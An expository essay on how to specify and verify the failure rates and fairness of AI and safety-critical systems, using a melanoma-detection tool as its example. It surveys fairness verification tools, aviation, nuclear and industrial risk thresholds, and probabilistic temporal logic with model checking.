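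The figure is a rule of thumb for enforcement and does not define discrimination. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. In April 2025, a presidential order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on such gaps, but it did not repeal the underlying statute.

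As a specification, the bare ratio has a measure, an operating domain (the applicants for a job) and a threshold, but no confidence level. This matters most when few people apply. Suppose ten men and ten women apply for jobs, and the employer gives each of them a 50% chance of being hired. There is a 28% chance that the women's hiring rate will fall below four-fifths of the men's, and the same chance of the reverse, so an even-handed employer would fail more often than not. With many applicants, an employer can pass despite a gap too large to put down to luck. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply and the employer hires 50% of the men and 41% of the women, the ratio is 0.82, which passes, although luck could not plausibly explain hiring 900 fewer women than men.

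A ratio also depends on whether it compares successes or failures. If the lesion tool detected 95% of melanomas in one group and 80% in another, the ratio of detection rates would be 0.84, which is above four-fifths. But it would miss 5% of melanomas in the first group and 20% in the second, which is four times the rate. For rare and serious failures, a limit on the miss rates themselves is safer.

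### Verifying a fairness claim

A tester can add the missing confidence level by calculating a range for the ratio instead of a single figure. The system passes if the whole range lies above the threshold and fails if the whole range lies below it. If the range includes the threshold, the tester needs a more precise calculation or more data.

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues compute such a range without sampling in *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017). Their tool, FairSquare, needs the code of the decision program and a *population model*, a second program that generates imaginary applicants with stated frequencies. FairSquare translates both programs into logical formulas that together describe a region of possible applicants, such as all the minority applicants whom the program would hire. The probability of that outcome is the region's volume, weighted by how common each kind of applicant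 is. FairSquare fills the region with non-overlapping boxes whose volumes are easy to calculate. Each new box raises the lower bound on the probability, and the tool tightens an upper bound in the same way.

In their example, a hiring program uses an applicant's college ranking and years of experience but is not given ethnicity. The population model assumes that minority applicants tend to come from lower-ranked colleges. The upper bound on the hiring ratio dropped below the threshold of 0.9, which proved that the program failed even without access to ethnicity. When the researchers multiplied the weight on experience by five, the lower bound rose above 0.9 and the program passed.

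Bastani and colleagues replace the exact calculation with random sampling. Their tool, VeriFair, draws imaginary applicants from each group, runs the decision system on them and estimates each group's success rate. It puts a margin of error around each estimate, combines the two into a range for the ratio, and stops once the range lies entirely on one side of the threshold. Ordinary margins of error are not valid for a tester who keeps looking at the results and stops when they seem clear. VeriFair uses one that is:

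margin = √{[0.6 × ln(*L* + 1) + 5/9 × ln(24/δ)] / *n*}

Here *n* is the number of applicants sampled from the group, *L* is the logarithm of *n* to base 1.1, and δ is the permitted chance that the true rate lies outside the margin. Looking at the data repeatedly widens the margin modestly. With 10,000 applicants per group and a total error probability of one in ten billion, the margin is 4.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 under a standard formula for a tester who looks only once.

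In the paper's hiring example, a program offers a job to anyone from a top-five college or with more than five years' experience. In the population model, men average 15 years' experience and women 10. The exact ratio of women's offer rate to men's is 0.864, so the program meets a four-fifths threshold. VeriFair would need roughly 17,000 simulated applicants of each sex to confirm this with the same tiny error probability. It would need about 330,000 for a threshold of 0.85, because that is much closer to the true ratio. If women averaged eight years' experience instead of 10, the ratio would be 0.75 and the same program would fail the four-fifths threshold.

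The paper's main comparison also shows this dependence on the population. Bastani and colleagues paired each of 13 small classifiers with three population models and set the threshold at 0.85. VeriFair finished all 39 cases within 200 seconds each. FairSquare exceeded a 15-minute limit on four, and the tools agreed on the other 35. All 13 classifiers passed under the population model that treated people's features as independent, but seven failed under each of the two models that included links between features.

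VeriFair also handled a much larger system, a neural network that recognises sketches of dogs. Together with the network that generated the test sketches, it had about 16 million parameters. To pass, the classifier had to recognise dogs drawn outside the United States at least 0.85 times as often as dogs drawn by Americans. The actual ratio was only about 0.59, and VeriFair took about ten minutes and 28,000 samples to find that the classifier failed. When the researchers moved the threshold to 0.59, almost exactly the true ratio, VeriFair had still not reached an answer after 96 hours.

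The one-in-ten-billion error probability covers only the chance of an unrepresentative sample, not the surely far larger chance that the population model is wrong. In the sketch test, for instance, the result applies to a generator's drawings and only indirectly to people's. Bastani and colleagues suggest that a tester without a population model could run VeriFair on real people as they arrive, but an unfair system might then make many decisions before VeriFair detected the problem. For the lesion tool, real data would mean patients with confirmed diagnoses, and the smaller group would limit the test because each group needs a large enough sample of its own. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) also counts the required sample separately for each group.

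Later tools are faster. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (2021) reports a method that checked each of a set of simple neural networks in under a second, while VeriFair took 62 times as long on average. Researchers have also returned to guaranteed bounds, which one recent method obtains by repeatedly splitting the input space. But *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) explains that the general problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) finds that methods that issue certificates typically face limits on the size of the system. Sampling is therefore more realistic for large models.

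### The European standard on bias

None of these tools supplies the threshold. In Europe, developers might look for one in prEN 18283, a draft standard on managing bias that a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC is writing to support the AI Act. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that experts had reviewed the draft in January and aimed to send it to the European Commission by 15 June, before a public enquiry. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, dates the draft November 2026.

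The standard could move quickly after that, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards may skip the final formal vote if the enquiry goes well, deferring comments to the next version. But a good result is not certain. ETUC reports that a companion standard on quality management did not get enough support in its enquiry, which closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments.

The published scope of prEN 18283 covers concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, but it mentions no numerical limits. The scope includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system", which suggests that they will have to decide how large a gap is too large. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that European standards bodies usually avoid hard value judgements, so the final text will probably leave that decision open.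 An earlier document, CEN and CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), covers demographic parity, equalised odds and other measures side by side. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide for Europe's equality bodies, lists ambiguous thresholds among the open challenges these bodies face.

### Statistical gaps and legal discrimination

Some critics of the whole approach argue that a gap between groups is not the same as unlawful discrimination. Chouldechova makes a related point, calling fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Under EU equality law, a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. US employers can similarly defend a test that is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Suppose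 a fire service and a library both require applicants to lift 40 kilograms, and both hire women at 60% of the rate for men. The ratio is the same, but the fire service has a much better chance of justifying the requirement.

Researchers have tried to build some of this context into the measure. Bastani and colleagues describe path-specific causal fairness, which leaves out the part of a gap that arises through a factor considered relevant to the job, such as education. All three classifiers they tested this way passed, including two that had failed demographic parity with the same population model. The causal test used a difference between rates instead of a ratio, so the treatment of education may not explain the whole change. More importantly, someone had to decide that education was a legitimate reason for the gap. A court might disagree, especially if the job did not need the qualification.

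A more modest defence is that a measure can trigger scrutiny without settling the outcome. The four-fifths rule works roughly this way, since a low ratio gives investigators a reason to ask the employer for a justification. I find this defence persuasive only where a high ratio does not automatically clear the employer, because an employer can treat individuals unfairly while keeping the totals balanced.

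For the lesion tool, the specification could require a review whenever the miss rates of two skin-tone groups differ by more than three percentage points, and allow patients or doctors to request one when the gap is smaller. It should also name the reviewers and state in advance which justifications they may accept. For example, having few patients with dark skin in the training photographs would explain a gap but not justify leaving it in place.

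## Setting the acceptable failure rate

Once the developer has decided what to count, someone must decide how much failure is acceptable. Regulators of aircraft, reactors, factories and drinking water have justified their limits in several ways. Some set the limit at a share of past accident risk or a small fraction of everyday risk, and some compared the new system with what it replaces. Others required risk to be reduced until a further reduction would cost far too much, or weighed costs against benefits. These methods can give very different limits for the same tool.

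### One in a billion flight hours

The best-known limit, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, grew out of the certification of Concorde. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that roughly a tenth of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems, so all system failures together should cause less than one severe accident in ten million hours.

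Checking that total meant adding up every hazard on the aircraft, which was impractical. The British authority therefore assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, meaning distinct ways in which its systems could cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The limit applies to each failure condition separately. An aircraft with 100 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a catastrophic failure about once in ten million hours.

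The FAA adopted the figure in 1982, but only as guidance. Rule 25.1309 itself sets this limit in words. It requires each catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects it to happen in the working life of all the aircraft of that type.

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives another derivation, starting from those words. If 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, they accumulate about ten million flight hours. To expect no catastrophe in that time, a manufacturer has to keep the total rate below about one in ten million flight hours. Dividing this among 100 failure conditions again gives one in a billion for each.

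Rushby adds that manufacturers now build thousands of some types. If 5,000 aircraft each flew the same hours, they would total about 500 million hours, and a failure condition exactly at the limit would have a 39% chance of happening at least once, which is hardly "extremely improbable". The FAA has kept the old values because aircraft designed under its guidance have proved acceptably safe in service, and it says the values are not goals for the accident rate.

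That safety record depends on more than the one-in-a-billion limit. Generally, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates it to be. A design calculated to meet the limit still doesn't comply if experience shows that the failure can occur. A health service that copied the single-failure rule could not let the lesion tool discharge patients on its own, because one wrong answer would be enough to miss a melanoma.

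### Software gets a level of rigour instead

A manufacturer can use the records of similar pumps to estimate how often a pump will break. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, explains in its *Introduction to DO-178C* that software fails because of design mistakes, and that engineers have no agreed way to calculate how often those mistakes will cause a failure. Complex systems also have too many possible states to test them all. The FAA therefore accepts "development assurance", a planned programme of reviews, tests and records for finding and correcting mistakes.

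Under DO-178C, the usual guidelines for software, each program gets a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. At higher levels, developers have to meet more objectives, such as tracing every requirement to code and tests. Rushby gives the number of objectives for the previous version, DO-178B, which used the same levels.

| Worst effect of a failure | Highest permitted probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) | Software level | Objectives in DO-178B |
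|---|---|---|---|
| catastrophic: several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | one in a billion | A | 66 |
| hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | one in 10 million | B | 65 |
| major: distress, possibly injuries | one in 100,000 | C | 57 |
| minor: some discomfort | one in 1,000 | D | 28 |

From level B to level A, the permitted probability of failure falls a hundredfold, but only one objective is added. The objectives concern whether the code is correct, and Rushby asks how more evidence of correctness can show that failures will be rarer.

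He takes up an answer from earlier researchers, who interpreted the claim about such software as a claim that it may be perfect. Perfect software would never cause a safety failure, however long it ran. More rigorous development raises the probability that the software is perfect. Suppose assessors think a program has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect, and that if imperfect it would fail at most once in 10,000 uses. The chance of failure on any one use is then at most one in ten million.

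Rigorous development cannot replace a measured failure rate for the lesion tool, because even a good version misses some melanomas. Aviation regulators do not require software to meet the one-in-a-billion failure rate that some people want for AI as "the aviation standard". A 5% miss rate is also far easier to test than one in a billion.

The aviation approach also depends on classifying the severity of each failure correctly. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had blamed a passenger crash on a software error. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The software did what its requirements described, but Boeing had classified unintended activation of that function as "major", which permits a probability 10,000 times higher than for a catastrophic failure.

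### A thousandth of everyday risk

In a 1986 policy statement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defined acceptable reactor risk relative to the risks people already face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of sudden death from all other accidents, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the local population's risk of dying from cancer. Accidents killed roughly one American in 2,000 each year, so the first limit comes to about one death per two million residents per year.

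These limits are hard to check directly, because engineers would have to predict how much radiation would escape, where the wind would carry it and how quickly people would leave. In 1990, the Commission therefore endorsed a subsidiary goal that reactor cores should suffer serious damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. If 100 reactors were all exactly at that limit, one core would be damaged per century on average. Core damage need not kill anyone. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, for example, melted much of the core but released little radiation. Like the lesion tool's developer, who counts cleared melanomas instead of deaths, the Commission limited an earlier event that is easier to analyse.

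The Commission chose 0.1% after workshops, public comments and a two-year evaluation, rather than deriving it by calculation. Many industry commenters had preferred 1%.

### Integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), which limit the probability of a dangerous failure. The limit is a probability per demand (each time the system has to act) for systems that are rarely needed, and a rate per hour for those in frequent or continuous use.

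| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

Suppose a chemical tank without protection would overflow once in ten years, and the plant's owner and the regulator will tolerate one overflow in 10,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail on at most one demand in 1,000, which is the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. This calculation depends on the tolerable overflow rate, which the standard leaves to its users to choose.

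These figures apply to random hardware failures. For software, as in aviation, the level determines which development techniques engineers should use. The per-demand column is for systems that have to act no more than once a year. A busy clinic would see melanomas much more often than that, so the column wouldn't apply there, even though a 5% miss rate would fall within its range for SIL 1 if each patient with melanoma counted as a demand.

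### Comparison, effort and cost

A regulator can also ask whether a new system is at least as safe as the one it replaces. The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles (Regulation 2022/1426) suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on accident data for the EU's existing buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Britain has refused to set a numerical target for self-driving vehicles. Comparison with existing systems is easy to explain to the public, but a regulator who relies on it accepts whatever level of harm people currently put up with, even when a much safer system would be cheap.

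British safety law deals with that problem by requiring employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed in a collapse. An employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Engineers call the resulting level of risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

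The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, added upper and lower risk thresholds in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It normally regards a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for workers, or one in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable. Below about one in a million, it regards the risk as broadly acceptable.

A regulator using cost-benefit analysis stops requiring precautions sooner than one using ALARP, at the point where the next precaution would cost more than it is worth. The US Environmental Protection Agency used this method in 2001 to limit arsenic in drinking water. The agency thought it feasible for water companies to reach three parts per billion, but it chose ten. It estimated that a limit of ten would cost about $180 million a year and bring benefits worth $140–198 million, while a limit of three would cost nearly $700 million and bring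 benefits worth $214–491 million. The agency also considered health benefits that it expected but could not price.

The EU's AI Act requires the risk that remains in a high-risk system to be "acceptable", and lawyers disagree about which of these rules applies. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the requirement as a version of ALARP. Schuett (2023), in *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, cites an article by Fraser and Bello y Villarino that argued for a cost-benefit reading of the 2021 draft. The choice could determine whether a developer has to pay for another safeguard.

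### A number for the lesion tool

The aviation method needs a record of past failures and their causes. Few clinics have one for missed melanomas, because doctors rarely follow up on moles they judge benign.

The nuclear rule would set an unreasonably strict limit for the tool. Suppose that missing a melanoma raises the patient's chance of dying from it by ten percentage points. If one photographed patient in twenty has melanoma and the tool misses 5% of melanomas, its errors add a risk of death of one in 4,000 per patient. To meet the nuclear limit of one in two million, the tool could miss only one melanoma in 10,000, and no dermatologist comes close to that. A tiny fraction of everyday risk is a reasonable limit for people who happen to live near a reactor, but the tool's patients already have a suspicious mole and would face some risk of a missed melanoma without the tool.

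Comparing the tool with clinicians is more useful, although the result depends on which clinicians. In the studies mentioned earlier, dermatologists who saw patients in person missed 6.2% of skin cancers, and those working from photographs missed 3%. A tool that missed 5% would do better than the first group and worse than the second. Both figures include skin cancers other than melanoma, so they are only a rough guide. The lesion tool also advises family doctors, so the fairest comparison is with the share of melanomas that family doctors miss without it.

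A lower miss rate also means more needless referrals. In the in-person study, DERM missed fewer cancers than the dermatologists but referred far more patients without cancer. If the study's rates held for 1,000 of the lesion tool's patients, 50 of them with melanoma, DERM would miss two melanomas and needlessly refer about 520 people. The dermatologists would miss about three and needlessly refer about 215. DERM would therefore make about 280 more needless referrals for each additional melanoma it found.

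ALARP and cost-benefit analysis are both ways to decide whether such a trade-off is worthwhile. In the hypothetical example above, the stricter setting finds one additional melanoma for every 150 needless referrals. If a needless referral costs £150, finding the additional melanoma costs £22,500. Suppose the health service values finding it at £15,000. A cost-benefit analyst would reject the stricter setting because its cost exceeds its benefit. Under ALARP, the developer would probably have to adopt it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate.

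Neither calculation shows who is harmed. A missed melanoma severely harms one patient, while needless referrals do smaller harm to many people, including patients with other skin diseases who wait longer and have no say in how the tool works. The developer bears little of either harm, but a missed cancer is more likely than a needless biopsy to lead to a lawsuit or bad publicity. The developer therefore has a reason to refer too many people, while a health service with a long waiting list has a reason to refer too few, so neither should choose the setting alone.

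### Objections to setting a number

Critics object that such numbers give a false impression of precision, and the FAA partly agrees. It acknowledges that data on component failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, so its guidance gives the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion, and the FAA may accept a calculated value of three in a billion. The British assumption of 100 failure conditions was also inexact. If they had assumed 1,000, the limit would have been one in ten billion. This imprecision is a good reason not to rely on the number alone, and the FAA doesn't. The imprecision matters less for the lesion tool, because a test on real patients also shows how uncertain the measured miss rate is.

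A system can also meet a limit on average risk while exposing some people to higher risk. The nuclear goal for sudden deaths protects the "average individual" near a plant, so it gives little assurance to a resident who cannot evacuate quickly. Aviation partly addresses this problem. If a failure matters only during landing, for example, the FAA expects the manufacturer to meet the limit for landings rather than average the risk over the whole flight. Under the same principle, the lesion tool would have to meet its limit for pale melanomas, and the hypothetical tool that missed 12% of them would fail.

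The worry about industry influence is harder to answer. A manufacturer has much more reason to lobby over a limit than any single patient, and it usually knows more about the system than the regulator does. Rushby describes how aircraft companies' own engineers do much of the FAA's software checking. He sees advantages in this, because they know the systems well, but it shows how much a regulator can depend on the companies it regulates. In the nuclear case, the Commission resisted pressure for a limit of 1% instead of 0.1%. Because the limits were stated as numbers, anyone could also see what the industry was asking for.

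Leaving out the number solves none of these problems. Teichmann asks how much bias or intrusion on privacy is acceptable under the AI Act, and finds no numerical threshold for such harms. The developer still applies a threshold in practice, just as it still applies a measure when none is stated. An unpublished threshold can be just as arbitrary and just as favourable to industry, and it is harder for patients to challenge.

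Sometimes nobody can calculate a meaningful probability. The FAA exempts emergency evacuation equipment from the probability requirements because too many factors can lead to an evacuation. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Similarly, a specification for harms to dignity can impose a duty instead of setting an acceptable rate.

### Fixing the confidence level too

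Whoever sets the threshold has to set the confidence level at the same time, because otherwise a developer could meet a strict threshold with weak evidence. For example, a tool could meet a 3% limit on missed melanomas at 50% confidence by catching 23 out of 23, while a 5% limit at 95% confidence would require it to catch all of at least 59. A tool that really misses 7% of melanomas would catch all 23 about 19% of the time, but all 59 only 1.4% of the time.

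The aviation and nuclear limits have no confidence level, because engineers check them mainly by analysis. The FAA asks manufacturers to allow for uncertainty conservatively, and the Commission chose mean estimates of risk. A regulator who copied one of these limits for an AI system and checked it by testing would have to add a confidence level.

### Who may set the threshold

The famous numbers have less legal force than their reputation suggests.

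| Limit | Where it appears | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| one in a billion flight hours | FAA guidance | voluntary; only the words "extremely improbable" bind |
| 0.1% of everyday risk | NRC policy statement | not a regulation |
| one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years | Commission's instructions to its staff | a benchmark for staff |
| safety integrity levels | IEC 61508 | voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them |
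| one death per ten million vehicle hours | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | indicative; manufacturers may use other measures |
| one in 10,000 a year for the public | Health and Safety Executive guidance | guidance; the duty to reduce risk binds |
| ten parts per billion of arsenic | US drinking water regulation | binding |

A number can still matter a great deal without being law. NRC staff describe how the 1986 policy influenced the guidelines for deciding whether existing plants must make safety improvements. But the arsenic limit is the only one in the table that is fully binding, and the only one an inspector can check with a routine measurement. A large enough trial can also measure the lesion tool's miss rate, so a binding limit is more practical for the tool than for an aircraft.

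The AI Act does not set an acceptable failure rate. Teichmann expects standards bodies and regulators to work out acceptable levels over time. Schuett explains that standards matter because a developer who follows a harmonised European standard benefits from a legal presumption that its system complies. Where such standards are missing or insufficient, the European Commission can write "common specifications". Companies that develop general-purpose AI models largely set their own risk tolerances.

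Standards committees have the technical knowledge to define a miss rate and decide how to test it, but they have a weaker claim to decide how many missed cancers are acceptable. The same is true of notified bodies, the private assessors that check many medical devices in the EU. Levy and Perl propose that an authority set the number. For melanoma detectors, the Commission could do this through a common specification, if the standards left the threshold and the confidence level open. Following the nuclear example, it could publish provisional figures, try them out and invite objections from patients as well as manufacturers before making the figures final.

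## Writing the requirement in probabilistic logic and checking it against a model

Once an authority has set the threshold, someone has to write the requirement so that two engineers cannot read it differently. Ordinary English makes this hard when a requirement involves time and chance. Suppose the lesion tool's specification includes this sentence: "If the tool cannot read a photograph, a doctor will look at it within two days at least 99% of the time." The two days could start when the family doctor takes the photograph or when the tool fails to read it. The 99% could be a share of the unreadable photographs or of all photographs. If the tool cannot read a second photograph either, the two days might start again. A developer and a regulator could sign the agreement and later discover that they had understood it differently.

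Engineers can avoid this by using a *temporal logic*, a mathematical notation for statements about the order and timing of events. A probabilistic temporal logic can also express limits on how likely those events may be. Each formula has one meaning, and a computer can check it against a mathematical model of the system. The logic is useful for requirements about what happens over time, such as whether a referral leads to an appointment, but a miss rate for single photographs is a ratio and hardly needs it.

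### States, paths and probabilities

The best-known notation of this kind is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). It treats a system as a set of *states*, which are snapshots such as "photographed", "referred" or "seen by a dermatologist". The system moves from one state to another in steps, and for the lesion tool one step could be a day. A *path* is one possible sequence of states, such as one patient's history. Temporal operators describe paths:

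| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X *a* | *a* is true at the next step |
| F *a* | *a* is true eventually (now or at some later step) |
| G *a* | *a* is always true |
| F≤k *a* | *a* is true within *k* steps |
| *a* U *b* | *a* stays true until *b* becomes true, and *b* does become true |

The operator P sets a limit on probability. To evaluate P≥0.95 [F *referred*] in some state, a computer adds up the probabilities of all the paths from that state that eventually reach a referral. The formula is true if the total is at least 0.95.

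Three requirements for the lesion tool show how this works. The first is that the service should refer nearly every patient with melanoma. Starting from the state in which a doctor has photographed a melanoma, the formula is:

P≥0.95 [F *referred*]

Writing the requirement as a formula shows that it has no deadline. The operator F means "eventually", so a referral ten years later would count. Replacing F with F≤14 would require the referral within 14 days.

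The second requirement is that referred patients should get an appointment quickly:

P≥1 [G (*referral sent* implies P≥0.9 [F≤14 *seen*])]

The outer part applies the rule at every step of every path, except for a set of paths with total probability zero. The inner part requires that, whenever a doctor sends a referral, the patient has at least a 90% chance of seeing a dermatologist within 14 days. *Referral sent* is true only on the day the doctor sends it. If it stayed true until the appointment, the formula would also require, on each later day, that every patient still waiting has at least a 90% chance of being seen within 14 days of that day, which is much stricter.

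The third is that the tool should almost never discharge a patient before a doctor has reviewed the photograph:

P≥0.999 [(not *discharged*) U *reviewed*]

Because of how U works, this formula also requires the review to happen, which the English sentence does not. A photograph that sat in a queue forever would violate the formula. The developer and the regulator would have to decide whether they want this extra requirement.

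### NASA's structured English

Few engineers or regulators can write such formulas reliably. NASA's Formal Requirement Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets them write requirements in FRETISH, a restricted form of English, and translates the result into logic. The original tool could not express probabilities, but Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues extended it to do so in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025).

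The main example, requirement P-006, comes from the aerospace company RTX, which was studying a system for autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing. It concerns runway incursions, where something is on the runway that should not be. FRETISH divides a requirement into seven fields, but only the component, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory.

| Field | Requirement P-006, lightly reworded | Purpose |
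|---|---|---|
| Scope | in auto-takeoff mode | the modes in which the requirement applies |
| Condition | whenever there is an incursion | what triggers it |
| Component | the sensor selection component | the part that must comply |
| Shall | shall | marks the requirement as compulsory |
| Probability | with probability > 0.99 | how likely success must be |
| Timing | at the next timepoint | when the response must happen |
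| Response | satisfy "incursion detected" | what must be true |

Leaving out the details of the mode, the core of the resulting formula is short:

G (*incursion* implies P>0.99 [X *incursion detected*])

FRET writes its formulas in PCTL\*, a more general logic in which one P can cover a combination of temporal operators.

The extension also added a second kind of condition. "Upon" an incursion means at the moment it begins, while "whenever" there is an incursion means at every step while it lasts. In P-006, "whenever" requires the system to keep detecting an aircraft that stays on the runway, whereas "upon" would require only one detection at the start.

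FRET has a template for each combination of scope, condition and timing. The original version had eight options for scope, two for condition and ten for timing, which gave 160 templates. The new condition added 80 and the probabilistic requirements added 320, for a total of 560.

### Why the position of the probability matters

Mavridou and colleagues considered three positions for the probability field. Putting it just before the response would have made it useless, because in any one state the system either has detected the incursion or has not. The probability that the response is true in that state is therefore always 0 or 1.

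Putting it at the beginning would have caused a worse problem. P-006 would then require that, with probability above 0.99, the system detects every incursion at the next step. Suppose an incursion happens in one take-off in 1,000. A system that never detected any incursions would still satisfy the requirement in 99.9% of take-offs, because there was nothing to detect. Logicians call this *vacuous satisfaction*. Similarly, the lesion tool could meet a 99% requirement covering all photographs while failing on every one of the few it cannot read.

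The researchers therefore put the probability field directly before the timing. The probability then applies only once an incursion has happened, so a useless detector cannot look good just because incursions are rare.

### Checking the translation

A tool that translates requirements can make mistakes. Mavridou and colleagues proved that their algorithm always finishes and produces a grammatically correct formula. Such a formula can still differ in meaning from the English requirement, so they also tested whether the meanings matched.

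The test compared two independent calculations. A program generated small random models, each with a limited number of possible paths. An *oracle*, a separate program that works out the expected answer, followed every path, checked whether it met the requirement and multiplied the probabilities along it. The model checker PRISM then evaluated FRET's formula on the same model, and any disagreement indicated an error. The researchers tested all 560 templates this way, using over 7,000 models.

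This caught a mistake that is easy to miss by eye. An early version of the translation used an "optional" ending for a mode where it needed a "weak" one. With the optional ending, a requirement for auto-takeoff mode applied only if the mode eventually ended, so in a model where the mode never ended, the requirement did not constrain the aircraft.

The researchers acknowledge that the testing is not exhaustive. They also describe the oracle as comparing each path's probability with the limit separately, whereas P adds the probabilities of the successful paths. If the oracle worked that way, two equally likely routes to detection would each fail a limit of 0.9 even when their combined probability met it, so the description is presumably simplified.

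P-006 shows that a requirement's English explanation and its formula can still differ. According to the paper, the system must detect the incursion at the next step unless the current step is the last one in auto-takeoff mode. But the published formula joins the two parts with "and", so it requires detection and also requires that the current step not be the last. An incursion in the mode's final step would therefore violate the formula, although the explanation exempts it.

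The researchers tested the new language on 391 real requirements from earlier research, a public benchmark and the RTX project. FRETISH could express 334 of them, or 85%, including all 21 from RTX. Most of the other 57 needed time limits or combinations of operators that FRET does not support. For example, it cannot express a limit on the chance that a queue fills up between 0.5 and 2 time units from now, because its time windows must start at zero. About 70% of the 334 followed five templates, so a regulator who learned those five could read most of the requirements.

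The 85% figure measures what the language can express, and doesn't show how often an engineer would use it correctly. The researchers spent about 30 hours, or nearly an hour and a half per requirement, checking the RTX requirements in discussions with a partner there who already knew formal logic. The partner expected FRET to make the work accessible to ordinary engineers, but warned that conditions and modes have meanings a novice would not guess.

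The logic cannot correct a wrong number either. The English version of another RTX requirement specifies detection "with probability greater than 0.99%", while its FRETISH version specifies a probability greater than 0.9999. A detector that caught one incursion in 100 would satisfy the first but fall far short of the second. The engineers almost certainly meant the stricter figure, but only they could confirm it.

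### Checking a formula against a Markov chain

*Probabilistic model checking* calculates whether a mathematical model satisfies a formula. The simplest suitable model is a *Markov chain*, in which each state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state, whatever happened earlier.

Suppose an aircraft's camera takes five frames in which the system could detect a vehicle on the runway, and the requirement is that it misses fewer than one vehicle in 10,000:

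P<0.0001 [F *missed*]

The chain has a state for each of the five frames, plus "detected" and "missed". In each frame, the system has a 0.9 chance of detecting the vehicle and a 0.1 chance of moving on to the next frame, or to "missed" after the fifth. The model checker works backwards from the fifth frame, where the probability of a miss is 0.1. From the fourth, it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. From the first, it is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so the system meets the requirement with a tenfold margin.

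Now suppose that in one encounter in 1,000 the vehicle is hard to see, perhaps because of fog, and the system detects it in each frame with a probability of only 0.2. In those encounters, the probability of a miss is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 33%. The overall probability is:

0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.32768 = 0.00034

This is about one in 3,000, or 34 times the first result, and the system now fails. Nearly all the misses come from the one encounter in 1,000.

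The developer could easily overlook the difference between the two models, because the chance of detection in a single frame, averaged across all encounters, falls only from 90% to 89.93%. A test on 10,000 unrelated frames could not reliably distinguish the two rates. Putting 89.93% into the original chain would not correct it, because the result would still be about one in 97,000. The original chain is wrong because it treats the five frames as independent, when fog that hides the vehicle in one frame will probably hide it in the next.

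As with the nurse who reviews cleared photographs, the calculation is exact, but the answer is only as accurate as the model. The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, which covers more general systems, has this problem on a larger scale. A regulator who accepts such a result should therefore ask for evidence about the model's assumptions, usually starting with independence.

### Loops, choices and the size of the model

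Working backwards is not enough when a system can return to an earlier state. Suppose that, when the lesion tool assesses a melanoma, it refers 86% of photographs, clears 4% and cannot read 10%, in which case the doctor takes another picture. Let *x* be the probability that the tool eventually clears the melanoma. Either it clears the first photograph, or it fails to read it and the process starts again:

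*x* = 0.04 + 0.10*x*

The solution is 4.4%, which is within the 5% limit. For a larger model, the checker writes one such equation for every state and solves them together. This example assumes that the result of each new picture doesn't depend on earlier ones, which may be false for a lesion that is hard to photograph.

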